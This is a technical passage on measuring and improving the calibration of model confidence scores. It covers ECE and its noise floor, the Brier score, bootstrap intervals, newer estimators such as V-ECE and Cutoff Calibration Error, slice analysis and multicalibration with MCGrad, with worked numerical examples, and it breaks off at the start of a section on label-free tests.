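The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means reporting the true probability gives the best (lowest) expected score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.25.

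ECE lacks this property, and a useless method can easily score well on it. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) replaced every confidence from an image classifier with a single number, the classifier's average accuracy on a separate set of images. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, lower than the 0.026 from temperature scaling. Accuracy stayed at 85%, so a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would have presented this method as the best. The Brier score, computed over all the image classes, worsened from 0.227 to 0.275.

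A better Brier score doesn't prove that confidence has become more useful. In the example with 200 answers, replacing both confidence levels with 0.65 would improve the Brier score from 0.245 to 0.2275, because removing the calibration error lowers the score more than losing the resolution raises it.

Some tests compare a model's confidence with its accuracy over many attempts at a question, instead of with the correctness of one answer. When this accuracy is estimated from k attempts, chance variation inflates the squared error. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting a(1 − a)/(k − 1) from each question's squared error, where a is the observed share of correct attempts. With 7 correct answers in 10 attempts, the correction is 0.023. The correction is the same for every confidence method, so it changes their scores but not their ranking.

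### Why small samples exaggerate the error

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and gives 20 answers with confidence 0.7. We expect 14 to be right, but exactly 14 will be right only about 19% of the time. On average, the observed accuracy differs from 0.7 by about 0.08. A good approximation for the average gap is

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n_b),

where p is the confidence and n_b is the number of answers in the group.

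ECE averages the absolute values of these gaps, so chance excesses and shortfalls don't cancel out across groups. With ten groups like this one, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.08 on 200 answers and about 0.03 on 2,000.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured this effect for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on WinoBias, a set of sentences that tests for gender bias. The study drew 100 random subsets at each of several sizes from a pool of 771 examples. ECE averaged 0.263 with 50 examples and 0.240 with 500, and its standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The second standard deviation is probably too low, because the subsets of 500 share most of their examples. For independent samples of 500, it would be about 0.013.

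The upward bias was modest here because the model was badly miscalibrated. If confidence is far above accuracy, chance makes the gap larger in some samples and smaller in others, so the average stays about right. The bias is greatest for well-calibrated models.

### Simulating the noise floor

The noise floor is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. It takes only a short program to simulate:

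1. Keep every confidence score from the real test.
2. Mark each answer correct at random, with a probability equal to its confidence.
3. Compute ECE with the same bins as in the real test.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and record the average and the 95th percentile.

For the 200 answers above, the simulated ECE averages about 0.03, with a 95th percentile of about 0.065. The observed ECE of 0.10 is therefore hard to explain by chance. The share of simulations with an ECE at least as large as the observed one is a p-value for the hypothesis that the model is perfectly calibrated.

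*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) used 300 such simulations for each of four groups of decisions. The 95th percentile of the simulated ECE was about 0.05 for a group of 681 decisions and 0.20 for a group of 25. Two groups had an ECE within the range expected by chance. The model was overconfident on one of the others and underconfident on the last. Without the simulations, a reader might have tried to fix the confidence estimates for all four groups.

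The floor also depends on the scores because, as *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) points out, it varies with how the cases spread across the bins. Two models can therefore have different floors on the same questions, so each needs its own simulation. Subtracting the average floor from the observed ECE usually corrects too much, because a miscalibrated model has less upward bias than the simulated one.

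Lane notes that with enough data, a statistical test will reject perfect calibration for any real model. A gap of half a point may be statistically significant on 100,000 answers and still make no practical difference.

### Intervals and sample sizes

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with a different sample of questions. A program draws rows from the table at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the table contains, then recomputes the measure. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. For the signed gap in the example, the interval is about 0.03 to 0.17.

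If the table contains several answers to the same question, the program should draw whole questions rather than individual answers. Five answers to each of 200 questions contain less information than answers to 1,000 different questions, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. *Blind Spots* (2026), which asked models to predict whether they would complete tasks in a computer terminal, resampled whole tasks 1,000 times for this reason.

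The bootstrap works well for the Brier score and the signed gap but less well for ECE, because resampling adds chance variation to data that already contain some. In the example, the resampled ECE values centre on about 0.12, although the observed ECE is 0.10. An interval for ECE will also almost never include zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model, so it can't replace the noise-floor simulation.

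To compare two models on the same questions, a tester can repeatedly draw a set of questions and compute the difference between the models' Brier scores on each set. This is more precise than checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap, because both models are scored on the same easy and hard questions in each draw.

Estimating a model's accuracy on answers it gives with confidence 0.9 takes about 140 such answers for a margin of error of five percentage points at the 95% confidence level, and about 860 for a margin of two points. If only a tenth of the model's answers have confidence 0.9, the whole test needs ten times as many answers.

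For an overall ECE computed from n answers in B equally full bins, the average noise floor is about 0.8 × √(B × p(1 − p) / n). With ten bins and an average p(1 − p) of 0.2, lowering the floor to 0.02 takes about 3,200 answers, and lowering it to 0.01 takes about 12,800. A one-point difference between published ECE values therefore means very little when they come from a few hundred questions.

### Changing the average or the bins

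Lane counted 82 major calibration metrics, with about ten new ones a year since 2017. Most testers need only a few of them.

Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps, averages them, and takes the square root of the result. In the example it is √0.020 = 0.14. A model with a ten-point gap on every answer would have the same ECE of 0.10, but its root-mean-square error would be lower, at 0.10. The squared version suits applications where one large error is worse than several small ones.

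Squaring also makes it easy to remove the bias from chance. For each group of answers with the same confidence, the corrected squared gap is

(accuracy − confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n_b − 1).

In the example, the average falls from 0.020 to 0.018, and its square root falls to 0.13. The corrected average can be negative when a model is close to calibrated, and a negative result is a sign that the test found no measurable error.

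Language models often give high scores, so equal-width bins may put most answers in the top bin and only a handful in each of the others. Equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of answers, avoid these tiny groups. But they are a poor fit for verbalized confidence because they can split a large group of identical scores arbitrarily among several bins. Grouping answers by their exact score is simpler and avoids this.

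Any fixed bin boundary can make ECE jump when scores change slightly. If a boundary lies at 0.9, raising many scores from 0.899 to 0.901 moves those answers to another bin, which can noticeably alter ECE. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) removes the boundaries by letting each answer influence nearby confidence levels, with less influence further away, before computing ECE. The method sets the width of this smoothing automatically. Błasiok and Nakkiran's Python package, relplot, implements it and draws the matching reliability diagram.

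The jumps may be rare in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) found that binned ECE closely tracked a smoothed version on real image classifiers.

### The cumulative-difference measure

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, avoid both bins and smoothing. They sort the answers from lowest to highest confidence and keep a running total of the errors:

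C_k = (1/n) × Σ (outcome_i − confidence_i), summed over the first k answers.

If the model is calibrated, C_k stays near zero. If it is overconfident over some range of scores, C_k falls steadily across that range. The measure is the highest value of C_k minus the lowest, including the starting value of zero. It equals the largest total error over any continuous range of confidence, as a share of all answers.

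In the example, the running total is 0 after the 100 answers at 0.6 and −0.10 after the 100 at 0.9, so the measure is 0.10. For a perfectly calibrated model with many distinct scores, its expected value is about 1.60σ, where

σ = (1/n) × √(Σ confidence_i × (1 − confidence_i)).

Here σ is 0.029, so 1.60σ is 0.046. For data with only two distinct scores, 0.046 is somewhat too high, because the running total matters only at the end of each group of tied scores. Simulating the floor, as for ECE, handles ties correctly.

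The main advantage of the cumulative measure is that it has no settings for a tester to adjust after seeing the results. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also prove that it approaches zero for a calibrated model as the data grow, whereas binned ECE stays above a fixed positive value if the bins keep getting narrower and the number of answers in each stays limited. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) adopts the cumulative measure for these reasons. The proof matters less for ECE with ten fixed bins, because its noise shrinks as the sample grows, but such bins can still hide errors inside them.

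### The ranking-based estimator

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, estimate the squared calibration error by comparing neighbours. They sort the answers by confidence, multiply each answer's error by the next answer's error, and average the products:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (y_i − c_i)(y_{i+1} − c_{i+1}),

where c is confidence and y is the outcome. If the model is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average about zero. If confidence is too high in some range, both errors tend to be negative there, so their product tends to be positive. On average, the estimate never exceeds the true squared error.

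The ranking estimate was always closer to the reference value than binned estimates were, both on simulated data and on four models that classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Using ten bins worked well for two of the sentiment models but not consistently for the other two. The simulations are stronger evidence because the true error was known, whereas the reference for the sentiment models was itself a corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

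The estimator also gives a quick test of perfect calibration. The test statistic is √n × rankECE divided by the square root of the average of c²(1 − c)², and a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level. But this test can miss an obvious error in a small sample. If we put the tied answers in the 200-answer example in random order, the statistic averages only about 1.4, even though a direct check of the 0.9 group finds its accuracy more than six standard errors below 0.9. Comparing only neighbours lets the test find errors that change rapidly with confidence, but uses the data inefficiently when the error is the same across a whole group.

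The basic formula assumes no two answers have the same confidence, but Chatterjee and Barber extend it to ties in an appendix. For verbalized confidence, the corrected squared gap given earlier is simpler and equals the average product over all pairs of answers with the same score.

### Estimators that fit a recalibration function

*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) treats binned ECE as a form of recalibration. The accuracy in each bin is a corrected confidence, and ECE is the average size of the correction. The flaw is that the same answers are used to determine the correction and to measure its size, so random variation in a bin's accuracy counts as miscalibration.

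Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, separate the two steps. They fit a recalibration function g on most of the answers, then use the remaining answers to compute the average of

sign(g(c_i) − c_i) × (y_i − c_i).

They rotate the parts so that each answer is held out once. The function g only has to classify each confidence as too high or too low. If g classifies 0.9 as too high, and the held-out answers at 0.9 are right 72% of the time, those answers contribute an average of 0.18 to the estimate. If g wrongly classifies a calibrated 0.6 as too low, the held-out answers are as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. The expected estimate is therefore never above the true error. Averaging separately over the confidences that g classifies as too high and too low also shows how much of the error is overconfidence.

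Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on predictions from 176 classifiers of tabular data. They replaced the real labels with random ones drawn from a fitted model so that they would know the true calibration error. Most estimators that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of an estimator called V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. V-ECE's estimate was typically 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the true squared error.

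However, the practical gain over a simple method was small. For the absolute error, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the default version of V-ECE. Estimators that reused the data were also better at ranking the classifiers by this error. Many of the classifiers were well calibrated (the median true error was 0.012), so the results may differ for language models with errors ten times as large.

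### Can a measure be both testable and actionable?

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, argue that a calibration measure should have both properties. It is testable if a finite sample can reliably show whether the measure is low, without assumptions about the data. It is actionable if a low value guarantees that decisions based on the scores are close to the best possible.

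ECE is actionable, in that it limits how much a system can lose by using its confidence scores as they are. Suppose a system accepts answers with confidence of at least τ, and the penalty is τ for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − τ for rejecting a right one. Rossellini and colleagues show that no other rule based on the same scores can reduce the average penalty by more than the true ECE.

But ECE is not testable in general. A probe might give 1,000 answers 1,000 different scores between 0.69 and 0.71, with 700 of the answers right. Perhaps every answer had a 70% chance of being right, so the true ECE is close to zero. Or perhaps the exact score determines whether an answer is right, with 70% of scores always going with right answers and 30% with wrong ones, so the true ECE is about 0.42. No score occurs twice, so we can't tell from the data which case holds. The second is far-fetched, and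 we could rule it out by assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, but any guarantee about the ECE would then depend on that assumption.

This objection matters less for verbalized confidence than for token probabilities and probes, which rarely produce the same score twice. When a model states only 20 or 30 different scores, a tester can collect many answers at each one and estimate the ECE directly.

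Distance from calibration is the smallest average change to the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. It is testable but not actionable. In an example modified from Rossellini and colleagues, a model is right 75% of the time and gives 0.74 to every right answer and 0.76 to every wrong one. Changing all the scores to 0.75 would make them calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01. But a system that accepts answers scored 0.75 or above would accept every wrong answer and reject every right one. The ECE is 0.385, which does reveal the problem.

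Their compromise, Cutoff Calibration Error, is the largest total error over any range of confidence:

the maximum over ranges I of |(1/n) × Σ (y_i − c_i)|, summed over answers with c_i in I.

This equals the cumulative-difference measure when computed from a sample. It is 0.195 in the example with scores of 0.74 and 0.76, so it also reveals the problem. It can't exceed the true ECE, and it is testable for any kind of score.

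Cutoff Calibration Error gives a narrower guarantee for decisions than ECE does. Switching to another rule with a single cut-off can reduce the average loss by at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error. Rules with several cut-offs might do better, but Rossellini and colleagues argue that few people would want them, giving the example of taking an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Considering only single cut-offs seems reasonable when deciding whether to accept an answer or send it to a reviewer, because higher confidence should always make acceptance more likely.

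In 100 simulations with known probabilities, low values of ECE and Cutoff Calibration Error went with low excess costs, while distance from calibration was often uninformative.

The theoretical guarantee for testing is very loose. With 95% probability, the sample estimate is within about 22.4/√n of the true value, where n is the number of answers. With 1,000 answers the margin is 0.71, which is too wide to be useful, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 200,000 answers. Simulation gives much tighter results for testing perfect calibration.

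A low expected calibration error can also hide a large gap between confidence and accuracy at a rarely used confidence level, because the measure weights the gap at each level by its share of all answers. If the overall value is 0.02, the average gap among the 10% of answers with the highest confidence could still be 0.20. A tester who plans to accept only those answers should measure their accuracy directly.

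*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) extends the idea to benefits and harms that a user specifies. It compares the benefit the user would expect from the model's probabilities with the benefit they actually get, and finds the range of expected benefit where the total difference is largest. This is useful when some wrong answers are much more harmful than others.

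### Which measures to report together

No single number covers calibration, discrimination and sampling error. For most tests, the following set is enough:

| Measure | Value in the 200-answer example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram with counts and error bars | 20 points overconfident at 0.9 | Errors that cancel within a point |
| Signed gap with a bootstrap interval | +0.10 (0.03 to 0.17) | Overconfidence at one level that offsets underconfidence at another |
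| ECE with its simulated noise floor | 0.10 (95th percentile of the floor: 0.065) | Direction of the error, and discrimination |
| Cumulative-difference measure | 0.10 | Large errors at rarely used levels |
| Brier score, with the score for a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy | 0.245 (constant: 0.2275) | Whether poor calibration or poor resolution is to blame |
| AUROC | 0.55 | Calibration |

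A tester should also report the number of questions, the refusal rate and the binning rule, and choose the binning rule before seeing the results. If the system will use a particular confidence cut-off, the accuracy above and below it is often more useful than any summary score.

Good results on all of these measures don't show whether confidence depends on the particular answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated questions of varying difficulty. One estimator gave a random 0 or 1, with 1 more likely on easier questions. It ignored the answer, but its AUROC was above chance because it separated easy questions from hard ones. The paper therefore adds checks of whether confidence stays the same when an answer is reworded without changing its meaning, and whether it changes when the model gives a different answer to the same question.

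## Finding errors that cancel out in the average

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Half the questions are about medicine and half are about geography.

| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| Geography | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.20 |
| All | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The model is badly calibrated on both subjects, but its overall calibration error is zero. Finer bins would not reveal the problem because every answer has the same confidence. For the same reason, recalibration based only on confidence cannot fix it.

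The hidden error still matters to someone who asks only medical questions, because the model is overconfident on those. If medical questions grow to 80% of the total, the model becomes overconfident by 12 points overall. A tester who finds the split can also make the confidence scores more useful. Replacing the score of 0.7 with 0.5 for medical questions and 0.9 for geography questions lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17 and raises the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.74.

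### Choosing slices

Slice analysis measures calibration separately on subsets, or slices, of the inputs. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy is a good first measure because it shows which slices are overconfident or underconfident.

Good slices to check first are those where accuracy probably differs more than confidence does, such as slices by topic, language or question format, long questions, and questions about recent events. Slices that lead to different decisions are also worth checking early. If a product shows medical answers to patients without review, calibration on medical questions matters more than average calibration.

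The definition of a slice must not depend on the correctness label. For example, accuracy is zero on the slice "questions the model got wrong", so even a well-calibrated model will look overconfident there.

### False alarms from testing many slices

In a slice of 100 answers with confidence 0.7, the measured accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about nine points. If a tester checks 20 such slices of a perfectly calibrated model's answers, and the slices don't overlap, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a gap between confidence and accuracy larger than that margin. The largest of the 20 gaps will average about ten points.

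One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each slice by dividing the 5% significance level by 20, which raises the margin from nine points to about 14. This is stricter than necessary when slices overlap, because their errors tend to occur together. The tester can handle overlap correctly by extending the noise-floor simulation. In each round of simulated labels, they divide each slice's gap by its standard error and record the largest result. The 95th percentile of these results is the threshold for the real data.

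Another remedy is to search for slices in one half of the data and measure them again in the other half. This also gives a fairer estimate of the error's size, since the worst of many slices usually looks worse than it is.

*Measuring multi-calibration* shows how misleading a search can be if it doesn't adjust for slice size. In one experiment, a model predicted whether Californian households had a tablet computer, using data on 134,094 households. A program generated up to 1,000 subgroups by repeatedly picking a random feature, splitting the households at its median value, and continuing with one half until about ten households remained. It included the groups from every stage, large and small.

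Recalibration cut the cumulative-difference measure for all households from 0.057 to 0.004, but the highest value in any subgroup rose from 0.41 to 0.53. The worst subgroups were so small that a perfectly calibrated model would have averaged about 0.2 on them. When the study scaled each subgroup's value by its expected noise, it found that recalibration had reduced the worst result from 0.057 to 0.017, in line with the overall improvement.

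### Estimating the error at each input

A tester can only check slices that someone has thought of. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for miscalibrated regions without a list of slices. They estimate a signed error for every possible input x:

δ(x) = E[correct − confidence | input = x],

where "correct" is 1 or 0. They call this function the miscalibration field. Its sign is the reverse of the one in the table above, so a negative δ means overconfidence.

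At a confidence of 0.7, the observed error on a single question is either +0.3 or −0.7, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. The method therefore averages the errors on similar questions, in five steps.

1. **Represent each question.** The starting point is the language model's own activations at the last token of the prompt. A small neural network converts them into 128 numbers, which give the question a position φ(x) in a new space. Training will decide which questions end up close together.

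2. **Average nearby errors.** Each labelled question receives a weight of exp(−distance²/σ²), where the distance is between positions in the new space and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The estimate of δ is the weighted average error. If three neighbours have weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 and errors +0.3, −0.7 and −0.7, the estimate is −0.12/1.6 = −0.075. Averages of this kind are known as kernel smoothing.

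3. **Train the network to separate opposite errors.** Training maximizes the average squared estimate. In the medicine and geography example, a space that mixes the two subjects gives estimates near zero, while a space that separates them gives −0.2 and +0.2, for an average square of 0.04.

4. **Penalize isolated points.** The network could cheat by placing every question far from all the others. Each estimate would then equal the question's own error, and the average square in the example would be 0.21, far above the correct 0.04. To prevent this, the training adds a penalty for any question whose neighbours' weights sum to less than 20.

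5. **Choose the settings on new data.** The width σ and the strength of the penalty affect the result, and the true δ is unknown. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add the estimated δ to each confidence on a separate validation set and choose the settings with the lowest Brier score. A correct field lowers the score from 0.21 to 0.17 in the example, while a field fitted to noise tends to raise it.

They first tested the method on simulated data with a known δ. In one test, 10,000 points formed three clusters. At a confidence of 0.7, the true accuracy was 0.46 in the first cluster, 0.70 in the second and 0.86 in the third, yet the overall reliability diagram showed nearly perfect calibration. On held-out points, the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, although the method was not given the cluster labels.

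A second set of simulations used errors that varied smoothly from place to place. Accuracy declined when the errors were both small and changed sign over short distances. Choosing settings by Brier score usually lowered the correlation only slightly compared with the best settings (a median loss of 0.008), but the loss reached 0.56 in one of the weakest cases. The simulated points had only two coordinates, so the task was much easier than it would be with real language.

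### Hidden errors in twelve language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then studied 12 open base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Ministral-3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice exams: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and MedMCQA, which covers medicine. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of responses, each labeled to show which response a person preferred. For this benchmark, confidence was the model's probability that the first response was preferred.

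For each of the 48 combinations, they formed an overconfident slice (estimated δ below −0.05) and an underconfident one (above +0.05), and compared smooth ECE in the worse slice with that on the whole test set. The difference was at least 0.06 in 18 combinations, where the worse slice held an average of 41% of the test questions. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, the difference was 0.13, and the slice held 36% of the questions. Other combinations showed almost no difference. On MedMCQA, it was no more than 0.002 for any of the three Qwen3 models.

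Learning the space helped, since the worse slice's error exceeded the overall error in 80% of combinations with the trained network, compared with 58% when raw activations replaced it.

A large difference between a slice and the average does not prove that opposite errors cancelled, because it would also appear if the model were overconfident at high scores and the slice contained mostly high scores. A reliability diagram would already show that overconfidence. This explanation is especially plausible for HH-RLHF. A model whose preferences are too strong gives scores that are too high above 0.5 and too low below it, so errors of both signs appear even if the type of question makes no difference.

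The shuffled-label test suggests this happened to some extent. For six combinations, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training and validation labels 20 times and reran the whole search each time. For Ministral-3-14B on HH-RLHF, the difference was 0.117 with real labels and 0.000 with shuffled ones. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.135 with real labels and 0.063 with shuffled ones, which is above their threshold for a notable result.

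The paper attributes the remaining structure to random fluctuations, but the 0.063 varied by only 0.007 between shuffles, which points to something systematic. Shuffling leaves the confidence scores in place, so the model still looks overconfident on high-scoring questions and underconfident on low-scoring ones. The search can learn this pattern and slice the questions by confidence. A stricter test would draw each label at random with a probability equal to the model's accuracy at that confidence. This would keep every error that a reliability diagram can show and remove any that depends on the question.

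### Correcting the confidence locally

Better evidence that the question itself matters comes from comparing corrections. Adding δ directly to the confidence can give impossible values, such as 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead move the confidence part of the way towards 0 or 1:

new confidence = c + (1 − c) × tanh(α|δ|) if δ is positive or zero,

new confidence = c − c × tanh(α|δ|) if δ is negative,

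where c is the old confidence, tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, and the validation set determines α. With α = 1, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.92 when δ is +0.2 and 0.72 when δ is −0.2.

They compared this local correction with temperature scaling and with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from confidence to accuracy. Across the 12 models, these two standard methods, which use only the confidence, improved calibration on the full test sets. However, they had inconsistent effects on the discovered slices and often made calibration worse on questions that were already well calibrated. The local correction reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident slices without harming the well-calibrated questions. Its advantage over isotonic regression on the worst slice was greatest where the estimated field varied most.

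This supports the claim that the same confidence can correspond to different accuracy on different questions. The comparison favours the local method because the same field defines the slices and supplies the correction, although none of the three methods used the test labels beforehand.

The method is demanding, since it needs access to activations and the data sets had between 12,000 and 193,000 labelled questions. It also doesn't show what the questions in a region have in common. On MMLU-Pro, the overconfident and underconfident regions for Qwen3-8B each contained a mixture of subjects, so someone would still have to read the questions to find out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not test post-trained models or free-text answers.

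### Requiring accuracy and calibration by category

A simpler check works with any model that returns text. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, divide each benchmark into categories, such as algebra and geometry, and require each category to meet two conditions:

- accuracy of at least γ
- a gap of at most τ between average confidence and accuracy.

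The study tested 13 models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA and two mathematics benchmarks. Each model wrote two solutions to a problem, chose the better one, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 in its choice. Three other language models judged which solution was better, and the choice counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict. Choosing between the two solutions at random would be right half the time.

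The strictest score averages the number of passing categories over all thresholds where γ is greater than τ + 0.5. A category can add to this score only if its accuracy exceeds 50% by more than its calibration gap. A perfect model would score one point per category, for a total of about eight to ten.

| Model | ECE (lower is better) | Strict category score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| JiuZhang3.0-7B | 0.199 | 0.019 |
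| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.260 | 0.209 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.272 | 0.123 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.291 | 0.126 |
| s1.1-7B | 0.293 | 0.142 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.385 | 0.000 |

JiuZhang has the best ECE of the six models but comes fifth on the strict score, where Qwen2.5-32B scores 11 times as high. Anyone choosing a model by ECE alone would pick JiuZhang, even though its confidence is nearly useless for deciding which choices to trust.

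The figures from Woo and colleagues fit a mix of well-calibrated and overconfident answers better than the cancelling errors they use to explain the reversal. About 54% of JiuZhang's confidences were near 0.50, and those choices were right 49% of the time. Another 44% were near 0.985, and those were right only 58% of the time. The first group is well calibrated because the model was guessing between two options and reported 0.50. Including this group lowers the average error, but it has no opposite error to cancel the 40-point error in the second group. A reliability diagram would show this. The ordinary Brier score, calculated from these figures, would be about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 from always reporting 0.5. The paper's figure of 0.049 is so much lower that it presumably comes from category averages.

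Ranking models by the strict score also requires caution. Even 0.209 is near the bottom of a scale that runs to eight or more. A single category with an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.04 adds 0.27 to a benchmark's score. The categories in TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA have only 24 questions each, so luck could explain much of the difference between models. Rankings on a broader version of the score stayed similar when Woo and colleagues regrouped all the questions in seven other ways, some of them random. They present this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that the rankings depend more on overall accuracy and calibration than on failures in particular subjects.

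Two further limits affect what the test can detect. First, the method averages confidence and accuracy within each category before comparing them, so errors can still cancel there. A category could contain 12 answers with confidence 0.9 that are right half the time and 12 with confidence 0.5 that are right 90% of the time. Its average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.7, and it would pass the calibration condition perfectly. (The paper's ECE has the same weakness because it averages the gaps over categories instead of over confidence levels.)

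Second, the labels are preferences of language model judges, which agreed unanimously on only 53% to 75% of pairs. When both solutions are right, the label still marks one choice as wrong. This was probably common in mathematics, where some models solved over 90% of the problems in one benchmark. When only unanimous verdicts are counted, JiuZhang still scores close to zero (0.047), but s1.1-7B rises to 0.996 and overtakes Qwen2.5-32B (0.597). JiuZhang's low score therefore seems reliable, but the order of the better models does not.

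For everyday testing, a table of each category's accuracy, signed gap and sample size is easier to interpret than the strict score and needs the same data.

### Calibration in many overlapping groups

Categories that don't overlap can miss errors in combinations. Consider a model with equal numbers of questions in four groups, and these values of confidence minus accuracy:

| | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
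| English | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Spanish | −0.20 | +0.20 |

If confidence is the same throughout, the average error is zero for English, Spanish, medicine and law. Only the combinations reveal the problem.

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated in every group of a large collection, where the groups may overlap. The idea originated in research on fairness, but it applies equally to topics and question formats. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, define it through the average

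Δ = |E[h(x) × g(c) × (correct − c)]|,

where h is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and g is 1 when the confidence c lies in a chosen range. Perfect multicalibration means that Δ is zero for every group and every range. An approximate version allows a small deviation, scaled to the amount of noise expected in the group.

Tax and colleagues measure violations by computing the cumulative-difference measure in each group, dividing it by the group's noise level σ, and reporting the largest result. A perfectly calibrated group averages about 1.6. Suppose two groups each have a confidence of 0.7 on every answer and a measured error of 0.05. If the first group has 10,000 answers, its σ is 0.0046 and its result is 11, which is strong evidence of miscalibration. If the second has 100 answers, its σ is 0.046 and its result is 1.1, which chance can easily explain.

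This scaling prevents the smallest groups from dominating, but the group with the worst result may not have the largest error. A group of 100 with an error of 0.30 would have a result of 6.5, so the group of 10,000 with an error of 0.05 would still rank first. It therefore helps to list the worst few groups with their sizes and unscaled errors. The expected maximum also increases with the number of groups, so the benchmark of 1.6 for a single group is too low for the worst of 1,000.

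### Repairing violations with MCGrad

When the groups are few and known in advance, fitting a separate temperature to each may be enough. MCGrad, a method and open-source package from Meta, needs only a list of features, such as language, topic and length. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that adds up many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Tax and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

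1. Give the trees the features of each case and its current confidence.
2. Train them to predict a correction to the confidence, on the log-odds scale.
3. Apply the correction, then multiply all the log-odds by one fitted number, usually close to 1.
4. Repeat with the new confidence as an input, and stop when another round no longer improves the results on validation data.

Each branch of a tree ends in a group such as "Spanish, medical, confidence above 0.8", so the trees find miscalibrated combinations without anyone having to list them first. Several rounds are needed because a correction changes which answers fall in each confidence range. For example, raising the confidence of some answers from 0.75 to 0.85 can create a new error among answers above 0.8.

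MCGrad has two safeguards against overfitting. It returns the original scores if the first round makes the validation results worse. It also requires c(1 − c), where c is an answer's confidence, to add up to at least 20 across the answers in each final group. This takes 80 answers at a confidence of 0.5 but about 2,000 at 0.99, where a small sample may contain no errors and lead the trees to raise the confidence to nearly 1. The second safeguard seems particularly relevant to language models because so many of their scores are close to 1.

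Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public data sets of surveys, loans and marketing, using logistic regression as the original model. MCGrad reduced the worst scaled group error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression, and had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 sets. Isotonic regression was slightly better at overall calibration. When they measured only a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad reduced the error by 54% on average, and a rival method that was given the list reduced it by 51%. When they limited MCGrad to one round, the remaining group error more than doubled on six of the sets.

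MCGrad also reduced the average log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, by 10%. Some of this gain may have little to do with calibration. Boosted trees can capture patterns that logistic regression misses, so MCGrad was partly replacing a simple model with a better one.

Results from Meta's own products are more convincing on this point because 27 of the original models were already boosted trees with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores. In live experiments, the MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of the 27. On a second platform, MCGrad lowered ECE for 86% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54%. But ECE rose by at least 8% for the worst tenth of those models, and by at least 26% for the worst tenth of a later group of 65. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly found setup mistakes that validation data can't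 protect against, such as training and test data from different populations.

*Measuring multi-calibration*, which shares several authors with the MCGrad paper, found isotonic regression competitive with methods designed for multicalibration, although it did not test MCGrad itself. The amount of data may partly explain why the two papers reached different conclusions. MCGrad's improvement ranged from about 3% on the smallest set, with 11,000 cases, to 93% on a set of 3.2 million.

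These results may not carry over to language models. MCGrad handles only two outcomes, which suits right-or-wrong labels, but Tax and colleagues did not test it on text. Users would have to supply features such as topic labels or embeddings. Calibration tests of language models tend to have thousands of labelled answers at most, so a short list of named groups, checked on fresh data, is probably a safer starting point than an automatic search over thousands of groups.

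## Tests without an answer key and tests with known probabilities

Calibration tests need correctness labels. Some errors in confidence are visible without any labels, because the probabilities of related claims have to fit together.

| Rule | Example of a violation |
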